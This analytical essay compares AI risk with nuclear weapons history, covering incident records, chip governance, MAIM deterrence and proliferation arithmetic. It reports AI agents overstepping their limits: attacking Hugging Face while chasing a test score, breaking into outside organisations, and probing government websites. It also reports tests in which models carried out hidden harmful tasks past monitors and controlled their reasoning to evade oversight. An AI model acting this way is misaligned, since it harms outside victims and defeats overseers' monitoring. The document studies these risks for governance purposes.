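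OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack, which suggests that its own test agents ran under weaker ones.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that its staff had set up wrongly. The earliest test was in April, and software planted by one model ran on 15 outside systems. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk that its models would behave in ways it did not intend from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

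In late September OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training its latest models within hours.

How often a model goes beyond its instructions in simulated tests depends heavily on the scenario, so a single rate can't describe its behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks that its agents had been working on, added tempting targets that were off limits, and removed the usual safeguards. Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But The Next Web reported in September that AISI's simulations had produced the opposite ranking. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on systems outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Part of the difference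 may be that OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted completed attacks, which also require skill.

### Compared with the nuclear record

| Event | Who made it public | How soon | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The developer | About two months after detecting it | A small number of break-ins |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | Three days | One company's systems |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, from April 2026 | The developer | Up to about four months | Three organisations |
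| Government websites, summer 2026 | The developer | Weeks or months | Probing |

The public has learned of AI incidents much sooner than it learned of most nuclear near misses. The official review of the 1983 Able Archer exercise did not become public until 2015, and the popular story of the submarine B-59 appeared forty years after the event. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack came out six weeks after the attack. One reason is that the targets of AI incidents are often private organisations that are free to speak. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

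The AI record is incomplete despite its speed. Like the nuclear lists, it is biased toward those who disclose the most, in this case companies that monitor their own models. All the known incidents in the table involve OpenAI or Anthropic. The record almost entirely misses people who run open-weight models, the fastest-growing group of holders. Nobody is in a position to report what happens on their private computers, and if a criminal used such a model in an attack, investigators would probably record an ordinary cyberattack.

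Even the companies see only what their monitoring catches. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a hidden harmful task while doing an assigned job. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning, but when the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. Fewer reported incidents in 2027 might therefore mean that models behave better or that they are harder to monitor.

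The nuclear false alarms did no harm, but a war that followed one could have killed hundreds of millions of people. AI incidents have done real but limited damage, and nobody has shown a short path from any of them to mass harm. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a test score, and they would have needed different aims and much greater access to cause a catastrophe. The AI record is more useful in one respect, because cyberattacks by AI come in all sizes. No government has attacked with a nuclear weapon since 1945, so there is no series of small nuclear attacks to study. With enough AI incidents, analysts could estimate how quickly their number falls as the damage rises, as insurers do with floods, but a handful of cases in about a year is far too few.

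### Why there is no yearly risk yet

The 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is almost useless for so short a record. If the period of dangerous AI began in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, there had been 18 quiet months by November 2026, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1.5), or 86%. If the period began when OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the bound is above 99.99%.

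As with nuclear near misses, nobody knows how likely each AI incident was to end in disaster, so a count of incidents is hard to interpret. It is also unclear what should count as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one or as 700, one for each agent that joined. The agents were copies of the same systems and shared messages, so their failures were not independent, but a failure that 700 agents can join is worse than one confined to a single agent.

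Calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks the agents carry out, which the companies do not publish. One figure that comes close is from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. If OpenAI then gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, the total number of such cases would rise by about half. The yearly risk depends on that total, so it would rise too, even though most people would call Astra the safer model.

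The models also change too quickly for past incidents to be a reliable guide to current ones. The American warning system stayed similar enough between 1977 and 1983 for Barrett and colleagues to use its alarm counts decades later. OpenAI replaced Sol, the leading model of July 2026, with Astra in September, and Sol's record is uncertain evidence about Astra, as the conflicting simulations show. Analysts could pool incidents from several generations of models, but only by assuming that the incident rate follows some regular pattern as models improve, and no one yet has the data to identify that pattern.

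## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails

The AI record is too short to give a yearly risk, so researchers keep returning to the nuclear one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Some look at the first attempts by scientists and governments to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Others adopt strategic ideas such as deterrence, or propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A newer group focuses on the safety rules for nuclear power stations rather than on weapons. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons can therefore undermine some of these comparisons without affecting others.

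The works concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. It is software, which inspectors can't weigh or count as they do uranium. It improves very fast, private companies build most of it, and governments have had no shock like Hiroshima to give them a common view of the danger. Critics conclude that nuclear models are of little use. Hatz replies that the ways a comparison fails can be instructive. Nuclear history supplies exact terms for describing a rivalry, including how the AI rivalry differs. It also offers warnings and shows that governments once seriously discussed handing a dangerous technology to an international body, which makes similar proposals for AI easier to raise.

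Soviet spies got the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite strict security at Los Alamos. In his 2022 study of the project, Toby Ord therefore rejects plans that postpone safety work until shortly before powerful AI arrives, because key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The warning applies more strongly to AI than to nuclear weapons, because a thief can copy an AI model more easily than a bomb factory.

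In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear work. RAND's Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as Hatz reports, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both gained by keeping the weapons from everyone else. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they have a similar shared idea of a stable balance. This is plausible, but it rests on two cases, and other historians of the plan also blame its failure on secrecy, domestic politics and the general hostility of the early Cold War.

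The review can't show whether the comparison improves anyone's judgement, because it included only works that set out to learn something from the nuclear case. Its defence of the analogy is also limited when it comes to estimating risk. People can take a vocabulary or a warning from a case quite unlike their own, but they can borrow a number, such as a yearly risk of 0.25%, only if the two cases are alike in whatever produces that number.

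### Warheads, weights and chips

A government helping another build a bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies can often detect this. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast this with AI models, which nobody can recall after release. Nuclear weapons spread to one state at a time, after years of work, and South Africa could eliminate its arsenal by dismantling six bombs. Thousands of people can download a released model in a day, and no government can delete every copy.

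The usual reply is that specialised chips are AI's equivalent of fissile material. Developers need huge numbers of them to train the most capable models, and only a few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues (2024), according to Hatz, argue that governments can control chips in ways that they can't control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker (2023), who studied how inspectors checked nuclear arms treaties, thinks that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before, but governments would have to concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

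Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, turn this into a design for halting dangerous training, modelled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. Governments would register chips, license their buyers and build limits into the hardware. The limits would be in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Existing proposals put the threshold for closer scrutiny at about 10^25 operations for one training run, or 10^20 operations a second for one group of chips. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

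10^25 / 10^20 = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

Real training runs are slower than this, because chips never work at full speed for long. Still, a group of chips at the second limit could pass the first in a few days, while inspectors of uranium plants have usually had months or years. AI inspectors would therefore have to know beforehand where the chips were and what they were running.

A fixed limit on computing power would also go out of date. The IAEA has used the figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If the requirement hypothetically halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the limit and still build a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing power. They suggest that a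 panel of experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing power than before.

Hatz reports two further limits that Sastry and colleagues recognise in their own comparison. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of publishing a trained model's weights. The second limit is more serious because chip controls work before training, when a developer needs a great many chips. Once somebody publishes the weights, a user needs only enough chips to run the model, and a home graphics card can already run models that match the best of a year or so before. Chip controls can therefore limit who builds the most capable AI first, and perhaps delay the next developer, but they can't keep the number of holders small as scarce uranium has.

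AI also lacks a clear line between peaceful and dangerous activity. Nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can check the enrichment percentage. France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel and some research reactors have used highly enriched uranium, so Klyman and Piliero go too far when they write that separating plutonium and enriching uranium to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. But AI has no measure comparable to the enrichment percentage, and the same model can help one chemist design a drug and another make a nerve agent.

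### Companies and individuals as holders

Only governments have held nuclear weapons so far. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. This difference weakens most of the tools that kept the number of nuclear states low. An American promise of protection gave South Korea less reason to want a bomb, but a company doesn't build AI out of fear of invasion, so a similar promise wouldn't change its plans. A treaty binds a company only through its government, and it has little effect on a person who has downloaded a model.

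The most capable systems, however, remain with a handful of firms, and in one respect these are easier to restrain than nuclear states. A government can inspect a company, fine it or close it down. Nobody could do that to the Soviet Union. This is why the works that Hatz found on nuclear power, where private operators also run dangerous plants, may be a better guide to the companies than anything about warheads. They propose that:

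- a developer should have to prove that its risks are below a set level before it goes ahead, as nuclear operators do
- the law should make the developer liable for a catastrophe and require it to carry insurance
- developers should decide in advance which kinds of incident count as reportable

These works are the most optimistic in the review. They assume that governments want to regulate, but a government in a race may not. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, points out that states may let their companies continue because they fear that any interference would give a rival the lead. Klyman and Piliero look for a remedy in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and so gives governments a reason to control them. An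 AI version would still need someone to trace a catastrophe to a company and then to its state, which would be hard if the attacker had used a model that anyone can download.

### Deterrence by retaliation and by sabotage

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can tell who attacked and can threaten something the attacker values. Missiles leave a visible trail, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an AI system could imitate another country's coding style and communications. A lone attacker may also be untraceable or willing to die.

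The nuclear comparison fails much more badly for small holders of dangerous AI than for governments, because large states still have nuclear weapons to deter each other with. The American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state completely. The state can cut its command systems off from outside networks, and a nearly successful attack might still leave it with dozens of warheads.

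The best-known attempt to adapt deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, sets out the idea. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give one country lasting dominance. The sabotage could begin with covert interference, continue with cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres. The paper deals with terrorists separately, by trying to keep dangerous AI out of their hands, so MAIM does not directly address small holders.

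Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

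The product is about 25%. It would be 15% if each figure were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. As in the scenario models of nuclear war, the steps depend on decisions that no leader has yet faced.

Critics mainly object that MAIM lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney name seven, including an unmistakable red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and near-certain success of retaliation. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival can't easily say which one justifies a strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main parties already believe in it, and that one of them may not.

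Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, offered a sharper objection, which Hendrycks quotes in his later reply. A country that gives up its project loses the project, and a country whose project is sabotaged also loses the project. The threat therefore gives it little reason to stop. The formula given earlier for a nuclear first strike shows how much this matters. Let π now be the chance that the project survives sabotage, V the value of finishing it, I the cost of protecting it, and D any damage beyond the loss of the project itself. Going ahead pays if V is greater than

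(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If protecting an AI project costs nothing and sabotage does no further damage, even a small chance of success makes the project worth continuing. If the chance of success π is 0.2 and the further damage D is 10, the value of success V has to exceed 40. If sabotage might grow into a war that does 1,000 in damage, V has to exceed 4,000. Only the threat of wider damage deters strongly, and that threat is also the most likely to start a war.

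MIRI reaches the same conclusion by asking what sabotage can achieve. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued, but more slowly. There were few games, and players may take risks that governments would not.

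In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM works by preemption, so it doesn't require retaliation or a known attacker. A rival that protects its data centres must spend time and money doing so, which raises I in the formula, and it reveals its intentions if it continues. They propose fully automated AI research as the red line, and expect that such research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can deter, since nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though no one knows exactly what the response would be.

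The distinction between preemption and retaliation is fair, but it makes attacks on nuclear programmes the relevant precedent, rather than Cold War deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The record of such attacks is mixed, and Iran responded to the bombing by shutting inspectors out of the sites. If AI projects responded the same way, the first act of sabotage would make it harder to see what they were doing, and so harder to decide whether to act again.

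Countries already struggle to see how far their rivals' AI has advanced. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, Washington might make the opposite mistake and think China was trying to build superintelligence.

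Suppose, hypothetically, that one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of these but also raise the alarm over 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. About two in three alarms would be false, and a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. A nuclear false alarm usually ended within minutes, when no missiles arrived, but no comparable event would show that a data centre was harmless.

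MAIM also conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous AI from small actors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that leading projects would need security strong enough to keep out thieves and terrorists, yet weak enough to let rival states monitor and sabotage the work. Inspections that both sides accept could resolve this conflict, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to lead to such inspections. MIRI considers this reasoning circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them.

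### Weapons in reserve and AI in constant use

Governments build nuclear weapons hoping never to fire them, whereas companies sell AI for as many people as possible to use every day. Any nuclear attack after 1945 would have been an extraordinary event that everyone noticed, which probably helped to discourage one. Because AI use is routine, misuse can look like ordinary use until the harm appears.

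Constant use also creates many more chances of failure. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks a day with access to dangerous tools, and each task has a one in a billion chance of starting a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.365 a year, which gives a yearly risk of about 31%. Lowering that risk to 0.25%, the median expert's estimate in the largest nuclear survey, would require a chance per task of about one in 150 billion. Confirming that rate to the usual 95% standard by waiting would take around 1,200 years without a catastrophe, even at a million tasks a day.

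AI is in constant use while nuclear warheads were held in reserve, but this difference is smaller than it looks, because the forces around the warheads were always operating. Crews flew armed bombers every day, and warning computers ran all the time. Most of the false alarms and accidents came from these routine operations. AI's constant use also has an advantage if its small failures resemble the large ones, because small failures are common enough to study. The nuclear powers had to learn mostly from near misses.

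It also changes what an agreement could cover. Klyman and Piliero think governments should agree on how they use AI, because they can't stop one another from having it. They cite the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for American and Soviet ships operating near each other but didn't require either navy to give up any ships. States could similarly warn one another of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of large training runs. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents pledged that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Such rules survive changes in technology better than a limit on a particular machine, but they bind only those who agree to them, which leaves out most small holders.

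### AI that acts against its holder's wishes

A warhead does nothing by itself, so the danger in the Cold War came from people and warning systems. Wildeford and Delaney say deterrence worked partly because the weapons were hard to lose control of. Advanced AI may pursue aims that its holder did not choose, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did on a small scale. Threatening the owner does not deter a system the owner no longer controls, and the system may not value anything that a government could threaten.

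The superpowers did have a version of this problem, since an officer could have launched without permission. American engineers responded with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from working without authorization. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked too. Jason Matheny, a former American national security official, has called for an equivalent for AI.

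An AI equivalent of the locks on nuclear warheads would be harder to share and to design. Hatz reports that Ding (2024), a study of nuclear safety cooperation, found that a country can pass on a complicated safety technology only through close technical work, which requires trust and risks exposing secrets. AI safety methods may well be similarly complicated. A lock on an AI might also have to stop the AI itself from getting around it, whereas a warhead's lock has to stop a person who has stolen the weapon.

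The risk of losing control of AI could give rivals a common interest sooner than nuclear weapons did. A superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten both China and the United States, so neither could gain from the other's carelessness. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to object to fully automated AI research for this reason. This danger would create the shared vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues consider necessary for a treaty, but only if governments believe in it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

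### A level of danger that keeps changing

Nuclear weapons largely stopped growing in power. The Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever built in 1961, and designers later worked mainly on smaller and more accurate ones. A government that could already destroy its enemy after a surprise attack gained little from another thousand warheads, which made it easier to agree on limits. Klyman and Piliero list advantages that don't level off among the features unique to AI. If each new generation of AI is worth more than the last, no government or company has a natural stopping point.

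Continuing progress in AI affects any arrangement for keeping the peace. *Against racing to AGI* expects deterrence to be temporary because chips and algorithms will go on improving. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. Deterrence also has to suit the speed of progress. In Delaney's account, China would have no time to react if AI advanced too fast, and if it advanced slowly enough, the United States might never gain the kind of lead that would justify sabotage.

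The nuclear standoff was not steady either, particularly at the start. Between 1949 and 1962 the two sides went from a few atomic bombs to thousands of weapons, some of them on missiles. Those years are probably a better match for a slow takeoff than the 1970s, when the main rules and habits were in place. But restricting the comparison to the most similar years throws away most of the evidence. The thirteen years from 1950 to 1962 passed without a nuclear attack, and the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk from so short a record is

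1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

Analysts who limit the nuclear record to the periods that best resemble AI are left with too little data to estimate the rate of catastrophe, while the longer record fits AI badly. Hatz sees a similar problem in the literature. As AI has advanced, researchers have shifted their comparisons from the discovery of fission to later treaties, and the most useful nuclear parallel may change faster than they can study it.

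### Smaller harms, better defences and the case for adaptation

Although several of these differences make AI look more dangerous than nuclear weapons, its harms could be much smaller, and people can often defend against them. No country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack, which is why the superpowers relied on threats of retaliation. Software companies, by contrast, can fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check their customers. Most holders of dangerous AI would also need materials, skill and luck to kill large numbers of people, whereas a government with nuclear missiles already has everything it needs.

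In an April 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to the misuse of AI, because the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling and stopping its spread would require ever more intrusive powers. She said governments should instead prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, also rejected the nuclear nonproliferation frame in 2025. They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that treating it like a weapon creates false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular uses.

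Whether adaptation works depends on how the buffer compares with the time needed to prepare. Suppose a capability reaches everyone six months after it first appears, and hospitals, banks and water companies need eighteen months to protect themselves. They would be exposed for a year. If controls on chips and on the release of models extended the buffer to twelve months, they would be exposed for only six. Nonproliferation and adaptation therefore help each other, and a government that gives up on nonproliferation because it can't last forever also gives up time to prepare. Toner's objection still applies, since those controls would concentrate power over an ordinary and useful technology.

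Cold War history offers some support for preparation. The superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack once enough of their missiles could survive one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, draws on such developments. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack and the country need not disrupt its own progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave their AI projects open to sabotage. If resilience protected a bid for dominance, it might frighten a rival into striking early.

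Defences can also fall short. AI can already turn published security fixes into working attacks, and an epidemic spreads faster than most countries can make a vaccine. In another paper, dated July 2026, RAND argued that resilience matters more as AI incidents become more severe and spread through infrastructure and supply chains, to the point where it may decide whether some organisations or even states survive. In a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), which Hatz describes, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because developers who feel safer release immature systems sooner. Better defences could similarly tempt governments and companies to take more risks.

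The case for treating AI as the lesser danger is therefore strongest for limited, repairable harms, such as most cyberattacks. It is much weaker for an engineered epidemic and weakest for a superintelligence that escapes control, where there might be no later chance to use a better defence. The table shows how each difference would change the risk compared with the nuclear standoff. These effects can't simply be added up, because one difference may outweigh several others.

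| Difference from nuclear weapons | Direction of the risk | What could offset or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy a released model | Up | Chip controls, for the most capable models and for a limited time |
| Companies hold dangerous AI | Unclear | Governments can regulate companies, but may not want to during a race |
| Individuals hold dangerous AI | Up | Most lack the materials and skill for mass harm |
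| Retaliation may have no clear target | Up for small holders, less so for states | Nuclear weapons still deter states; sabotage might restrain their AI projects but could start a war |
| AI is in constant use | Up | Frequent small failures give people a chance to learn |
| AI may act against its holder's wishes | Up | Rivals share an interest in preventing it, if they believe in the danger |
| The level of danger keeps changing | Up while capability grows faster than protection | Safety research and new agreements, if they keep pace |
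| Many harms are smaller and defences can improve | Down | Little time to prepare, or a catastrophe that allows no recovery, would cancel the advantage |

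## How the risk grows with the number of holders and the years

Most paths to nuclear war run between two hostile nuclear states, so a natural way to measure the effect of proliferation is to count pairs. Each of n states can face n − 1 others. Adding these up counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Two nuclear states form one pair, nine form 36, and ten form 45. If every pair were equally dangerous, the risk would have grown 36-fold as the number of nuclear states rose from two to nine.

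Few pairs of nuclear states are hostile, however. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed in 2024 spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. These include only about six hostile pairs of nuclear states: Russia and each of NATO's three nuclear powers, the United States and China, the United States and North Korea, and India and Pakistan. The danger from a new nuclear state therefore depends more on how many enemies it has than on how many states already have the bomb.

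### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

Some theorists think that adding nuclear states can make war less likely. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a gradual spread was "better than no spread and better than rapid spread", mainly because nuclear weapons make the damage from war so great and so obvious that leaders become careful. Doubt about destroying every warhead is enough to deter an attacker, because one or two surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities. Waltz noted that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, which no government would risk losing.

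He also rejected the idea that rulers of poorer countries would be too reckless for deterrence to work. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Idi Amin of Uganda made wild threats but became cautious when a response might have cost them power. And a frightened state without nuclear weapons might still run a ruinous conventional arms race and then fight a conventional war.

Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of a book that he and Waltz later wrote together, answered that states don't act as single rational minds. Stable deterrence requires that:

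- a state with the bomb does not attack a rival that is still building one
- both sides have weapons that can survive a first strike
- nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without permission

Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements because it is in their interest. Sagan thought that armed forces would often get in the way. Officers learn to think of victory in narrow military terms, prefer to attack on their own schedule, and leave the problems of the post-war world to politicians, so a preventive war can look better to them than to civilians. He drew much of his evidence from the United States because it was a hard test for his theory. He reasoned that if a professional force under strong civilian control had these problems, they would probably be worse in countries with military rulers or weak civilian leaders.

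The record since 1981 partly supports each side. No state has used nuclear weapons in that time, even though Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, only a year after both had tested bombs, so the weapons did not prevent war between them. But the fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would have expected. States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but no nuclear state has launched a preventive war against a rival known to have a bomb. Waltz had also pointed out that civilians can favour preventive war, citing Francis Matthews, President Truman's navy secretary, as one example.

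Governments might still be right to reject proliferation even if Waltz's theory predicts better than Sagan's. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Suppose each new hostile pair has a 95% chance of never fighting a nuclear war. Five such pairs have a 77% chance of all staying at peace, and ten have a 60% chance. With fourteen pairs, a nuclear war would be slightly more likely than not, even though Waltz would be right about nearly every pair.

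Knopf (2002) makes a similar point about policy in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*. He argues that nuclear weapons stabilise and destabilise at the same time, so a state has to weigh the two effects against each other even if one is usually stronger. In a hypothetical case, a bomb lowers the chance of a conventional war that would kill 100,000 people by 20 percentage points, but adds a 0.5% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 million. On average, the bomb prevents 20,000 deaths and causes 50,000, even though it prevents wars forty times as often as it causes them.

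### Deliberate and accidental war

*Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, modelled how the spread of nuclear weapons affects the chance of nuclear war. The two returned to the question fifteen years later. A 2018 literature review by Baum and colleagues found no other studies that modelled this effect.

A new nuclear state could make deliberate war less likely, because anyone planning a nuclear attack would have one more government to fear. Waltz thought an attacker could never be sure how the other nuclear powers would respond. But the new state could also start a war itself. Knowing that each state becomes more careful isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, argue that a model must predict how much each state's probability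 of starting a war changes, and that most models in economics and political science can't do this.

If nine states each have the same small probability of starting a deliberate war and a tenth state joins them, the total probability falls only if each state's probability drops by more than 10 percent. Nobody can measure such a probability that precisely, when even estimates of the total risk differ at least tenfold.

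The effect on accidents is simpler, because every new arsenal adds warning systems, officers and storage sites. Brito and Intriligator think that accident or other inadvertent behaviour is probably the dominant factor in how proliferation affects the risk. Suppose each of nine states has a 0.01% yearly chance of starting a nuclear war deliberately and a 0.02% chance of starting one by accident. When a tenth state gets the bomb, fear cuts each state's chance of deliberate war by 15%, but its chance of accidental war stays the same. The total yearly risk still rises, from about 0.27% to 0.285%.

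| | Nine states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate war | 0.090% a year | 0.085% a year |
| Accidental war | 0.180% a year | 0.200% a year |
| Total | 0.270% a year | 0.285% a year |

Waltz would be right about deliberate war in this case, but the total risk would still rise. It would fall if accidents were rare enough, or if new nuclear states kept their weapons more safely than the superpowers did. Sagan thought some of them might do so. He advised the United States and Russia to imitate states that keep very small arsenals, store the parts of their weapons separately and leave civilians in charge of the warheads.

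### The forecast for a nuclear Iran

The 2024 survey gives one of the few direct estimates of how much another nuclear state would raise the risk. The median expert gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, and said that if it did, their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise by half. Applying that increase to the median forecast of 5% gives 7.5%.

The implied difference between the two outcomes is larger than half, because the 5% already allows for the possibility that Iran gets the bomb. If the forecast is 7.5% in that case, and that case has a 25% chance, the forecast for a world in which Iran does not get the bomb has to be about 4.2%:

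(5% − 0.25 × 7.5%) / 0.75 ≈ 4.2%

A nuclear Iran would then make the catastrophe about 1.8 times as likely. This figure is rough because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

Going from nine nuclear states to ten adds 11% to the number of holders and 25% to the number of pairs. If the tenth were Iran, the number of hostile pairs would grow by about a third, since Iran's main enemies among the nuclear states are Israel and the United States. The experts' estimated increase in risk is larger than any of these. They may regard a nuclear rivalry in the Middle East as more dangerous than average, or expect other states to follow Iran. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

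The bomb itself may not cause all of the increase. If Iran has built one, diplomacy has probably also failed and the region is probably close to war, and the experts' forecasts may reflect that. So the survey doesn't show that preventing an Iranian bomb would lower the risk by the full difference. The experts also answered before the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, which changed both the chance of an Iranian bomb and what one would mean.

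### Holders whom deterrence does not restrain

Waltz's argument depends on two conditions that widely held AI would not meet. He had in mind governments with territory to lose, and he favoured a spread slow enough for them to "learn to live with" the weapons. He expected a new nuclear state now and then, not thousands of holders within a year or so.

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers an extreme case in a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In it, nuclear physicists in the 1930s discover a way to set off an atomic explosion with common materials, such as a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Anyone with modest skill could then destroy a city. Governments would have to ban the materials or watch everybody who used them. They would probably fail to stop everyone, and even a few people could destroy several cities.

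Bostrom's conclusion rests on three features of the present world. Governments can't watch their citizens closely enough to stop every secret preparation, states can't reliably cooperate to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He calls the small number of people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and deterrence has no effect on those who are willing to die.

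The size of this group matters little while there are few holders. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. The chance that at least one holder would use it is 0.1% among a thousand randomly chosen holders, 63% among a million, and above 99.99% among ten million. Today's AI models are far from easy nukes, but each obstacle that AI removes, such as the need for laboratory skill, brings the world closer to Bostrom's case.

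Holders with good intentions can also cause harm. In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if any one of them goes ahead, so in practice the most optimistic person decides.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would do harm, worth −1 on some scale. Each developer with such a model estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. No developer is malicious or unusually careless, but each has a 16% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 58% with five developers and 97% with twenty.

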